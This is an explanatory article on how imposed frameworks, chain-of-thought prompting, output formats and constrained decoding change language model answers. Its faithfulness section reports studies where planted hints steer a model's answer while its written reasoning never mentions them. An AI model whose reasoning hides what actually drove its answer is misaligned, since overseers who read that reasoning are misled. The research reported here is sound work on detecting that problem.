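# How Imposed Frameworks and Constrained Reasoning Shape the Conclusions of Language Models

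## What are analytic scaffolds, and where do they enter a model's reasoning?

An analytic scaffold is a structure that someone imposes on how a language model reasons or answers. For example, a doctor might tell a chatbot to go through a diagnostic checklist before naming a disease, a company's software might accept the model's output only in fixed fields, or a student might ask for "a utilitarian analysis" of a moral problem. Most practical uses of a language model involve at least one scaffold, since people rarely ask a model a question without indicating how to treat it.

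A scaffold can make a model's answers more or less accurate, and it can change the model's conclusion even when the facts stay the same. It also tends to produce text that looks like careful deliberation, with numbered steps and a verdict at the end. But how much the steps affect the verdict depends on how the model produces text.

### How a model produces text

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", where the model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The software around the model draws one token according to those probabilities. If it draws "all", it appends "all" to the text and runs the model again, and "the" now has a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the software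 draws a token that marks the end.

So the model's own words become part of its input, just as the user's words do. The standard loop never deletes a token, so if the model writes something wrong, it can only add a correction later.

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate tokens that a model writes before its final answer, which is close to the formal definition in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm and adds "think step-by-step". The model writes that it needs the third side, uses Pythagoras' theorem to get 13 cm, then adds the three sides to get 30 cm. When it does the addition, "13" is already in its input. Users can elicit a chain of thought with an instruction or examples, and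 developers can train models to produce one by rewarding it.

That last route leads to reasoning models. Developers train these models to write a long chain of thought before they answer, even when the user doesn't ask for one. They usually do this by reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, such as answering correctly. OpenAI released an early and well-known reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The chain a model writes for a particular question is its reasoning trace. According to *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026), the model usually writes the trace token by token until it produces a special end-of-thinking token, then writes its response with both the question and the trace in its input.

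### The points of entry

The most common scaffold is an instruction in the prompt, the text the model receives before it starts to write. The instruction may come from the user or from the system prompt, a block of instructions that a service's operator places before the user's message. An instruction that names a method or a viewpoint is a framework prompt. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of wording by holding the model, the input, the decoding procedure and the output format constant. In one experiment, the model labels whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. Replacing a neutral prompt with one that stressed support, incompatibility or missing information measurably shifted the labels for the same sentence pairs.

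Scaffolds can also enter through worked examples, where they are harder to see because nobody has to state the rule that the examples follow. Jurafsky and Martin report that examples with wrong answers can still improve performance, so a model seems to learn the task and the form of the output from them more than the answers. That form can include a way of reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) put four examples before each question, all with a consistent reasoning pattern, to serve as a template.

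An output schema tells the model which parts its output must contain. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, study schemas that require a rubric, a checklist or a verification query ahead of the decision. In one of their tasks the model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight rubric items true or false and then giving the score. Practitioners like this arrangement because they expect to be able to correct an item and see the decision follow. Such a schema dictates part of the analysis. Other schemas only package the result, for instance in JSON, a standard notation for labelled fields, and those are format constraints: they fix the form of the output and leave the task itself unchanged. (Whether they also leave the quality of the reasoning unchanged is disputed.)

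A model can ignore an instruction or a schema, but not constrained decoding, in which software checks at each step which tokens a required grammar allows, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest. If a grammar ruled out "all" in the textbook example, the probability of "the" would rise from 0.33 to 0.59 without any change to the model. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) wanted longer explanations from their models but decided against using constrained decoding to get them, because it could push a model into text unlike anything in its training data.

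One can also write the beginning of the model's output. The model continues from there because the loop treats all earlier text alike. Jurafsky and Martin show a prompt that ends partway through the answer, with an open bracket after "I believe the best answer is:", which makes an option letter almost certain to come next. Cox and colleagues start the answer with "Let's think step by step:". This also works inside a reasoning trace, where an inserted first sentence can steer everything after it.

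Length limits can be soft requests to be brief or hard cutoffs, which researchers call budget forcing. According to *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models*, budget forcing stops the trace after a chosen number of tokens, inserts the end-of-thinking token, sometimes with an interrupting phrase, and has the model answer from the partial trace.

The methods described so far leave the model's weights unchanged. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model turns input into probabilities. Training can also build a scaffold into the weights, where it operates without appearing in the prompt. Somov and colleagues found that their models often failed to update a decision after someone edited the checklist behind it. Stronger wording in the prompt helped only a little, while further training on preferred and dispreferred outputs helped substantially.

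### One question, four scaffolds

Take an invented question: "Should the town close Mill Street to cars at weekends? Answer yes or no." A user might put it to a model in any of these ways.

| Scaffold | What the prompt adds | What it settles in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | Nothing | Only the two permitted answers |
| Prescribed steps | "List who gains, then who loses, compare the two, then answer." | The topics and their order |
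| Named framework | "Analyse this as a utilitarian would, then answer." | What counts as a good reason |
| JSON fields | "Return JSON with the fields benefits, costs and answer." | The slots, their names and their order |

Only the framework prompt openly favors one way of judging, but prescribed steps and field names can also shape the model's reasoning, less visibly. A list of gains and losses, for example, has no natural place for the objection that the council lacks the legal power to close the street. If the programmer deletes the "costs" field, the model may still mention costs elsewhere, but no field is set aside for them. And if "answer" is the first field, the model writes its verdict before any reasons.

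A question asked without a scaffold is little more than a baseline for comparison, because the model still follows its training and often a system prompt that the user never sees.

### Two routes to a different answer

A model that samples its tokens does not have one reasoning trace in store for each question. It has a probability distribution over a vast number of possible traces, and each trace makes some answers likelier than others. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) writes the overall probability of an answer as a sum over all of them. With the scaffold added as a further condition on both factors, the sum becomes

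$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, scaffold}) = \sum_{\text{traces}} P(\text{trace} \mid \text{question, scaffold}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, trace, scaffold})$$

The first factor is the chance that the model writes a given trace, and the second is the chance that it gives the answer after writing that trace. A scaffold can therefore change which reasoning the model writes, how it draws an answer from that reasoning, or both.

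Suppose that traces on the Mill Street question focus either on pedestrians, in which case 90% end in "yes", or on shopkeepers, in which case 20% do. Given only the question, the model writes each kind half the time, so the probability of "yes" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. If a scaffold raises the share of pedestrian traces to 80%, the probability becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. The scaffold has raised the probability of "yes" by 21 percentage points without changing how often each kind of trace leads to that answer.

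A different scaffold could produce the same 76% without changing the mix of traces. If each kind still made up half the traces, but shopkeeper traces now ended in "yes" 62% of the time, the total would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.76. Someone who counted only the answers could not tell the two scaffolds apart. The first scaffold changes the written reasoning and the answers together, while the second changes the answers but leaves the reasoning reading as before. The second case is much more worrying for anyone who relies on the text.

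Scaffolds affect different parts of the sum depending on where they enter. Text placed at the start of the reasoning changes the first factor by excluding every trace that begins differently. A hard length limit cuts each full trace down to its opening part. Constrained decoding applied only to the answer changes the second factor and leaves the traces unchanged. An instruction such as "analyse this as a utilitarian would" stays in the input throughout, so it can affect both factors.

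There are far too many traces to compute the sum in full, so researchers estimate it by running the model many times. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single trace is an inadequate basis for claims about causes, and one of its experiments ran each question 100 times with a hint and 100 times without. The Mill Street numbers support this. One run with the bare question and one with the 76% scaffold would give the same answer about 53% of the time. About 13% of the time, the bare question would produce "yes" and the scaffold "no", wrongly suggesting that the scaffold makes "yes" less likely.

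### Reading and changing the model's internal state

Besides text, researchers can use as evidence a model's activations, the internal numerical states it computes while processing input, which they can measure and alter.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one piece of information from a model's activations, such as the answer the model is about to give. Cox and colleagues build theirs by averaging the activations from questions the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracting the average from those it answered "no". The more closely a new activation aligns with the resulting direction, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes".

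Activation steering adds such a direction to the model's activations while it writes. If this changes the answers more than adding an unrelated direction of the same size does, the direction has some influence on the model's behavior.

Probes can detect information that plays no part in a model's output, so researchers use steering to test whether the information affects what the model does. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, trained probes that could predict well above chance whether a model would follow an error planted in its reasoning, ignore it or correct it. Steering along the same directions mostly failed to change the outcome. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with steering, changing between 7% and 79% of a model's decisions about using a tool, depending on the model and the benchmark.

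### Three questions in place of one

An experiment cannot settle the question of whether a model "genuinely deliberates" as it stands. The technical literature has a narrower notion, faithfulness, which is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four requirements: each step must matter to the answer, the conclusion must depend on the reasoning, the text must disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. They call the four jointly necessary but grant that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly and report it accurately. This concession seems right, and it is a good reason to keep soundness out of the definition.

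Other researchers measure only one part of faithfulness but still call it faithfulness. Somov and colleagues call a model faithful if its decision causally depends on the checklist or rubric it wrote. In a popular family of experiments, researchers plant a hint in the prompt and count a trace as unfaithful if the hint changed the answer and the trace never mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava object that this confuses an unfaithful account with an incomplete one. When they applied other tests of faithfulness to traces that had failed the hint test, more than half passed for some models. The word "unfaithful" may therefore describe quite different defects in two papers.

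It is cleaner to ask three separate questions. The first is whether the answer was fixed before the model wrote the steps. A probe applied just before the reasoning begins gives evidence on this. If the final answer is already in the activations, the model is in a state of pre-commitment. The answer may also become fixed partway through the reasoning, as *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) often found.

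Dependence means that changing the steps changes the answer. To test for it, a researcher alters a number in the working, flips an item in the checklist or removes the reasoning altogether, then checks whether the model's conclusion changes.

Disclosure concerns whether the reasoning steps mention what influenced the answer. Researchers can test this only if they already know the cause, which is why so many experiments plant one. Dependence does not guarantee disclosure, because reasoning can measurably affect the answer and still omit other things that mattered, as Barez and colleagues note in an earlier version of their paper. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) likewise separates tests of whether the answer depends on the chain from tests of whether the chain omits influential information in the prompt, and points out that neither shows how much the answer depends on each step.

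A trace can pass one of these tests and fail another. Cox and colleagues gave five small models sentences about history and asked whether each contained an anachronism. Their probes predicted the models' answers almost perfectly before the reasoning started, so the traces fail the timing test. But when the researchers replaced the reasoning behind correct answers with a misleading version, more than half of the answers flipped in every model, so the reasoning could still change answers the models didn't need it to reach.

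Macar and colleagues found a different combination, in which the reasoning steps passed on dependence but failed on disclosure. They collected traces in which a hint had led a model to a wrong answer and the trace never mentioned the hint. They then added sentences from these traces to a prompt that contained the question but no hint. The model still gave the hinted answer more often, and the effect grew as they added more of the trace. The steps therefore influenced the answer, even though they never named the hint that had shaped them.

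Conversely, a model might truthfully write "the professor suggests B, so B" and still answer B if someone deleted that sentence.

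## Why does writing out steps change the answer?

The simplest scaffold is to have a model write out its steps before it answers. Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2022 by putting examples with intermediate steps into the prompt, which greatly improved results on arithmetic word problems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that users had to write new examples for every kind of task until Kojima and colleagues found that the sentence "Let's think step by step" alone helped on many benchmarks, though often less than task-specific examples.

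That sentence contains no information about the problem, so it is odd that it makes answers more accurate. One explanation is that each written step gives the model another round of processing and a place to keep the result. The other is that the steps serve as a template. The model was trained on many worked solutions, and once it starts to imitate their form, fewer continuations are plausible. Both explanations could be true, but they lead to different predictions about what happens when the steps are wrong, empty or out of order.

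### Steps as extra computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, regardless of how hard the question is. Within a layer, it can combine information from all earlier positions at the same time, but an operation that needs the result of another must happen in a later layer. A transformer can therefore do many operations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence.

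Suppose a coin starts heads up and six people handle it in turn. The first, third, fourth and sixth flip it, and the others leave it as it is. A model that writes the state after each person writes tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, heads. Each word depends only on the previous word and on whether the next person flips the coin, so the model needs just one simple update per token, however many people there are. A model that has to answer immediately must process everyone's actions in a single pass. If it combined the flips in pairs, then combined those results in pairs until one result remained, 64 people would take 6 rounds and 1,024 people would take 10. Because the model has a fixed number of layers, a long enough line of people would require more rounds than it can complete in one pass.

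The model can take a shortcut, though. Because the order of the flips doesn't matter, it only needs to count them and check whether the total is odd, and a transformer can count in parallel. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer of fixed depth can solve this kind of problem if its numerical precision grows slightly with the length of the input, and that in practice a single layer is enough. So the coin example shows how steps could help, but not that they are necessary.

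Shuffling five cups is a better test because the order of the swaps matters, so counting them isn't enough. Swapping the first two cups and then the second and third, for example, gives a different result from making the same swaps in reverse order. Li and colleagues trained small transformers to work out the result of a long series of such rearrangements. The models did well when they wrote out steps, but without steps their accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, which is what guessing among five options would give.

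Written steps also give a model more to learn from during training, which could explain the better answers. Li and colleagues controlled for this by training other models to predict the same partial results without feeding those results back in as input. These models did better than models trained on the answers alone, but they could not solve the cup task well either. Solving it well depended on feeding the partial result back in at the first layer, so that all the layers could work on it again.

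Complexity theory allows more general claims. Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers of gates, however long the input, when the gates include majority votes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how many intermediate tokens it takes to get beyond that class. For an input of length $n$ and a chain of $t(n)$ tokens, they proved that

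$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

The middle term is the set of problems that transformers can solve with a chain of that length. The left side means that some transformer can use about $t(n)$ intermediate tokens to do anything a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can do in $t(n)$ steps. The right side means that no such transformer can do more than a machine with roughly $t(n) + \log n$ memory cells.

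| Length of the chain | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No steps | Only problems in TC⁰ | The coin, by counting |
| About log *n* tokens | Little or nothing more | None known |
| About *n* tokens | Anything that involves tracking one of a fixed number of states | The five cups |
| A polynomial number of tokens | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time | Large systems of linear equations |

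The second row may be surprising because it shows that a logarithmic number of steps doesn't help. Li and colleagues give an intuitive reason. Suppose every token in the chain is either 0 or 1. For an input of 1,000 tokens, a logarithmic chain has about ten tokens, so there are only 1,024 possible chains, and a shallow circuit can try all of them at once and keep the consistent one. A chain of 1,000 tokens has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, too many for any circuit to enumerate. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of these results, lists logarithmic chains as still confined to TC⁰ under the usual assumptions about precision.

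Similar results hold for school mathematics. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that a transformer of fixed depth cannot directly evaluate arithmetic expressions or solve systems of linear equations at every length unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the input. Yet a transformer with five layers and a fixed width can write out the solution to an arithmetic expression one operation at a time. For example, (2 + 3) × (7 − 4) becomes 5 × (7 − 4), then 5 × 3, then 15. Feng and colleagues describe this as an increase in effective depth, since the chain of dependent operations grows with the text. They also trained transformers on these two tasks and two others. Models trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while models trained on enough written solutions learned the tasks and could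 solve longer problems than they had seen in training.

Steps can also make a problem easier to learn even when it can be solved without them. In one version of the coin puzzle, only some people's flips count and the learner isn't told whose. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) reports that as such problems grew, the number of training examples a transformer needed rose exponentially without steps and linearly with them. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) points out that a number of examples proportional to the number of people contains enough information to find the rule by ordinary Gaussian elimination. Elimination compares examples with one another, but the training method studied there averages the signal from all of them, and the paper proves that with this method the rule is hard to learn without intermediate results. *A Sharper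 Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) extends the benefit of steps to the version in which everyone's flips count.

Extra processing alone does not seem to explain why writing out steps helps. Wei and colleagues (2022) had the model write a row of dots as long as the solution would have been, and it did no better than when it answered directly. Li and colleagues explain that a dot carries no intermediate result back to the input. Pfau and colleagues (2024) found, however, that filler tokens could help transformers on some demanding tasks. The two findings are compatible because filler gives a model more positions at which to work in parallel. A row of dots still cannot extend a sequence of dependent steps, since every dot is the same when it is fed back as input.

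These theorems describe what a model could compute on arbitrarily long inputs with some setting of its weights, and several rest on widely believed but unproven conjectures or on an idealized form of attention. They do not show that a trained model uses its steps this way on a word problem with three additions, which it may well be able to solve in a single pass. Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating the theory to trained models a central challenge for the field.

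### Steps as a template

The template explanation grew out of studies in 2022 and 2023, in which several groups put worked examples with invalid reasoning into prompts and found that models still benefited. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites these studies as evidence that the format of the examples matters more than their logic. *Invalid logic, equivalent gains* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point.

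These results don't rule out the computational explanation. Bad examples still prompt the model to write steps, and its steps for the new question may be good. Li and colleagues cite some of the same studies to support their theory, which requires the model to write intermediate results of its own. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to look at the model's steps as well as the examples in the prompt.

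Yang and colleagues tested six pretrained models from the Llama and Gemma families, with between 2 and 70 billion parameters. They used nine datasets: three of arithmetic problems, four that need everyday or factual knowledge, and two of symbolic puzzles, one of which is the coin puzzle. Each prompt contained four worked examples. The researchers compared the models' text, the probabilities behind it and the activity of individual neurons with and without written steps.

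In the text, the researchers counted keywords that the model's output shared with its input. Models tended to take words for time and action, such as "before" or "add", from the worked examples, and numbers from the question, especially in arithmetic, roughly as someone filling in a template would. The researchers then defined a reasoning structure in which an operation on input quantities gives a new quantity, and a final statement gives the answer. In "3 + 2 = 5. So the answer is 5", the inputs are 3 and 2, the operation is addition and the new quantity is 5. They measured adherence by counting how often the output followed this pattern.

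To vary adherence, Yang and colleagues gave the models questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with worked examples written for GSM8K or for other datasets. Examples about sport, for instance, led to less adherence and lower accuracy than examples about arithmetic. Across prompts, the correlation between adherence and accuracy ranged from 0.75 to 0.92 in the five models they report, and was statistically significant in four. They conclude that steps help mainly by inducing a coherent structure, rather than through the logical correctness of each step.

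The correlations are high, but they probably rest on very few points. The non-significant correlation of 0.75 must come from seven points at most, because with eight or more it would be significant at the usual 5% level. The causes are also hard to separate. Arithmetic examples could raise accuracy and adherence separately, because they suit the task in several ways. And the structure that Yang and colleagues count consists of operations and their results, so a model that adheres to it more closely also writes out more intermediate computation. Either explanation would lead us to expect a high correlation. This part of the study did not vary logical correctness.

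At the level of probabilities, Yang and colleagues measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads probability over many tokens and low when it concentrates on a few:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

A model that gives "yes" and "no" equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that gives "yes" 90% has about 0.47 bits. With written steps, entropy was substantially lower, and it was lower for correct answers than for incorrect ones. The model also gave higher probabilities to the words that introduce and state the answer. Yang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the template narrows the space of possible outputs. But after "3 + 2 = 5. So the answer is", any competent model will give nearly all the probability to "5", because the sum is already written out. Low entropy at that point could therefore come from either a template or a calculation.

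The most unexpected result concerned neuron activity. Yang and colleagues counted a neuron as active when its output was above zero and averaged the count over all the tokens the model wrote. In the largest Llama model, writing out steps reduced the average on AQuA, a multiple-choice arithmetic set, from about 820,000 active neurons to about 790,000. Most of the change occurred in the last third of the layers, where its direction depended on the task. Fewer neurons were active there when answers were open-ended, as in GSM8K, but more were active when the options were fixed, as in the coin puzzle and AQuA. The researchers suggest that steps narrow the possibilities when answers are open-ended and make the model process each option more fully when the options are fixed. This explanation is speculative, and the average may partly reflect wording, because text with steps contains different words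 from text without them.

Almost all of the study's findings are correlations of this kind, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability findings, including theirs, are often suggestive rather than conclusive. Testing the template explanation properly requires altering the reasoning text.

### What happens when the reasoning is stripped and shuffled

In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) had three reasoning models write chains of thought, then damaged the chains in various ways and gave them back to the same models. They made each model complete the phrase "Thus, the answer is" so that it could not redo the reasoning. The most detailed results are for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, with ten chains for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition.

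| What GPT-OSS received along with the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original chain | 91.3% |
| The chain with its lines in random order | 90.9% |
| The chain with all letters removed | 90.0% |
| Letters removed and lines in random order | 83.3% |
| Letters and every occurrence of the answer removed | 58.7% |
| Letters and answer removed, lines in random order | 46.7% |
| Digits and answer masked, prose intact | 0.0% |
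| No chain | 4.0% |

In the fourth row, a model that receives only digits and symbols in jumbled order, without words, still gives the right answer five times out of six. Chen and colleagues conjecture that transformers treat a reasoning chain as something close to an unordered set of symbolic constraints.

But the jumble often contains the answer. In the one complete chain their paper prints, the answer is 70, and "70" appears seven times, first in "21+49 = 70". All seven remain after the letters are removed and the lines shuffled. A model that has learned where answers tend to appear could pick out 70 without following any argument. Removing the answer as well lowers accuracy from 83.3% to 46.7%, which means many of the correct responses depended on having the answer there to copy.

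Still, 46.7% is far above the 4.0% that GPT-OSS scores with no chain, so the remaining numbers are useful. But in the printed example, deleting the answer leaves "21+49 =", so the model needs only one addition to finish a calculation that an earlier, orderly chain had nearly completed. This fits the computational explanation well, since the intermediate results are the part of the chain that the model cannot do without. It fits less well with the idea that worked solutions are effective because of their prose and sequence.

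The prose in these mathematical chains seems to matter more than Chen and colleagues allow when they call it redundant. When they masked the answer but kept the question, also masking the letters in the chain lowered accuracy only from 73.3% to 68.1%. When they removed the question as well, masking the letters lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 18.8%. The words look dispensable mainly because the question already explains what the numbers are for.

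The order of lines mattered more in programming than in mathematics. The abstract reports a loss of less than half a percentage point from shuffling lines, but on a set of competitive programming problems the three models lost about 10, 7 and 2 points. This makes sense because the order of lines affects what a program does.

More importantly, Chen and colleagues shuffled chains that a model had already written in order, so a model could find the answer in the shuffled text without having to work it out. They acknowledge that they tested only how models extract an answer from a chain, and they leave open whether models could also write chains out of order.

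Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, intervened inside the model instead. They used attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, to estimate how much information passes through each token between the question and the answer. In Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, the tokens with the highest estimates were punctuation, line breaks, variable names and mathematical operators, while ordinary nouns and verbs carried little information. They then blocked information from 20% of the tokens and let the model regenerate its text. Blocking the tokens with the highest estimates changed 45.9% of the answers on GSM8K, compared with 29.5% for random tokens and 14.9% for those with the lowest estimates.

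So symbols matter more than ordinary words here too, but neither explanation, in its simple form, easily accounts for the importance of line breaks and punctuation. A line break has no mathematical content. Dong and colleagues think that such tokens gather the preceding context and pass it on. If so, part of the format may contribute to the computation. The two explanations would then overlap, because a familiar layout could give the model convenient places to collect and reuse its results.

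### Where steps help and where they don't

If writing out steps mainly provides sequential computation, it should help most on problems with many dependent operations and least on questions of fact. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), the largest survey of the earlier evidence, found roughly this pattern. It combined published results with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, and the gains were concentrated in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, answering directly was almost as accurate as writing out steps unless the question or response contained an equals sign. Much of the benefit came from carrying out symbolic operations, which a dedicated solver did even better.

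Writing out steps can also make answers worse. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu et al., 2024) tested models on tasks that people do worse when they put their thinking into words. Models also did worse on several of these tasks when they wrote out steps, including learning the patterns of an artificial grammar from examples and recognising faces. The relevant pattern in such tasks is hard to state, so trying to write it out may lead the model away from the answer. The models in both 2024 studies are now old, and the size of the effects has probably changed more than the kinds of tasks involved.

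Telling a model to think step by step has lost most of its value for reasoning models, which already write out a long chain of reasoning. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that the instruction gave these models only marginal gains and made their responses take 20% to 80% longer. According to the newsletter *Prompt Engineering, Summer 2026* (2026), the report measured gains of 2.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 3.1% for its o4-mini. Non-reasoning models improved modestly on average, but their answers became more variable.

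*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) points out that developers now also train models that are not strictly reasoning models on large amounts of step-by-step reasoning, so these models produce it without being asked. For example, Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, writes a complete solution when given only the text of a problem. Prescribing the steps may then interfere with how such a model would have solved the problem by itself.

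Most of the benefit of a thinking mode can appear at the first step of a response. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimates, at each step, how likely the model is to succeed if it continues from there. Turning on a model's thinking mode raised the share of responses that were already likely to succeed at the first step from 24% to 61%. This accounted for most of the improvement, while decisive turning points in the middle of the text contributed much less. A high estimate at the first step doesn't show that the later steps are unnecessary, because it assumes that the model will go on to write them.

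The steps still matter, even though the instruction to write them out has become less useful. In Meincke and colleagues' comparison, the reasoning models reasoned whether or not they were told to. Chen and colleagues came closer to removing the reasoning with a condition that allowed no chain. When GPT-OSS had to answer the AIME problems immediately, its score fell from 91.3% to 4.0%, and the other two models fell from 78.0% and 88.7% to zero. On graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-OSS fell only from 71.2% to 44.4%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

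## Does a required output format make the reasoning worse?

If writing out the steps helps a model reason, anything that disturbs the writing could lower its accuracy. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the study that started the debate, found large drops in accuracy under format constraints, even though these fix only the form of the output. It tested five models on the same questions in plain text and in several structured formats. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76.6% of the GSM8K problems in plain text and 49.3% when prompted for JSON with one field for the reasons and one for the answer. Llama 3 8B fell from 74.7% to 48.9%, and Claude 3 Haiku from 86.5% to 23.4%.

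Tam and colleagues compared three ways of getting structured output. In the loosest, the model answered in ordinary text and then converted the answer to the required format, which barely reduced performance. A stricter method was to ask for the format in the prompt. The strictest was JSON mode, a setting some providers offer that guarantees valid JSON. On reasoning tasks, stricter methods generally gave worse results.

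Some of the largest drops, though, came from the order of the fields or from output that could not be parsed. On a task that involves joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 scored 56.7% in plain text and under 2% in JSON mode, but every one of its JSON-mode responses put the answer field before the reason field, so the model answered before writing any steps. About 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON responses on GSM8K could not be parsed. When the prompt asked for JSON without naming any fields, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0% on GSM8K and GPT-3.5 scored 74.7%, close to their results in plain text. Only Llama 3 8B still lost about ten points.

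Gemini 1.5 Flash's score did not fall on GSM8K, and its score on the letter task rose from 65.4% to 77.0% with JSON. Structured output also tended to help with classification. When Gemini had to choose a patient's diagnosis from 49 diseases, it was right 41.6% of the time in plain text, 60.3% when the prompt asked for JSON and 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers prevents some mistakes in choosing one.

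Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean*, on the blog of .txt, a company that makes software for structured generation. According to the summary in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), Kurt argued that the prompts for structured and unstructured answers were not comparable, and reported that structured generation improved results in new experiments on the same datasets. The company has a stake in that conclusion, but the complaint about prompts is fair. When Tam and colleagues tried nine wordings of each prompt, Claude 3 Haiku's GSM8K score with JSON had a standard deviation of 23 points.

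### What blocking tokens does to the probabilities

Tam and colleagues assumed that JSON mode works by constrained decoding, which was the obvious suspect for the losses. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, write the rule for blocking ungrammatical tokens and rescaling the rest in essentially this form:

$$p_{\text{blocked}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ is allowed}]$$

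Here $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, and the last factor is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other. A token is allowed if it can begin a valid continuation, however unlikely the model is to write that continuation.

Suppose a model has worked out that the answer is one half and must enter it in a JSON field that accepts only a number. JSON has no notation for fractions, so "0.5" is valid and "1/2" is not. The model is more likely to write "1/2", giving the first token "1" a probability of 0.9 and "0" a probability of 0.1. The software enforcing the format allows both tokens because either can begin a valid number. But after "1" the probability of a valid continuation is only 0.01, because the model gives nearly all the probability to a slash. After "0" it is 0.9.

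| First token | Probability | Chance of a valid ending | Both together | Share with blocking | Share among valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "1" | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 90% | 9% |
| B: "0" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 10% | 91% |

Blocking leaves "1" at 90%. The software then forbids the slash, and the model has to finish with something like "1" or "1.2". So nine times out of ten it enters a wrong number, although it had the right answer. If one instead let the model write complete answers and kept only the valid ones, 91% of them would begin with "0". That corresponds to a different distribution, defined over whole outputs:

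$$p_{\text{valid}}(x) \propto p(x) \cdot \mathbf{1}[x \text{ is a valid output}]$$

Discarding invalid answers and trying again would take about ten attempts per valid answer here, and far more with a long output and a strict grammar. Lee and colleagues call exact sampling from this distribution intractable in general, and they cite a line of research on approximating it. That research assumes that the decoder, the software that picks the tokens, causes most of the loss.

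The effect of constrained decoding may also depend on a model's training. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo tested 11 models and found that constrained decoding often helped base models, which have only learned to continue text, but frequently made models trained to follow instructions worse at generation tasks.

### Most of the loss comes with the request

To separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it, Lee and colleagues ran the same prompts with and without blocking output that would break the format. They tested six open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters and four closed models, which outsiders can use only through a provider's servers. The tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, a typesetting language common in mathematics.

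In the open-weight models, requesting a format alone lowered accuracy on the three reasoning tasks by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and blocking lowered it by a further 1.6. Accuracy was significantly lower than with free-form answers in 72 of 144 comparisons across models, tasks, formats and the two decoding conditions, and significantly higher in 4. Blocking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy was slightly lower with it (55.7%) than without it (57.3%), and both were below the 61.5% for free-form answers.

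So better decoders can recover only a small part of the average loss. Blocking added more to the loss for mathematics in JSON, where the six models lost a mean of 6.6 points without it and 11.0 with it. A grammar can also forbid more than its author intended. The XML grammar that Lee and colleagues print allows any text in the reasoning field except the characters "<" and ">", which a model would normally use to write an inequality. That may explain some of the loss from blocking in XML.

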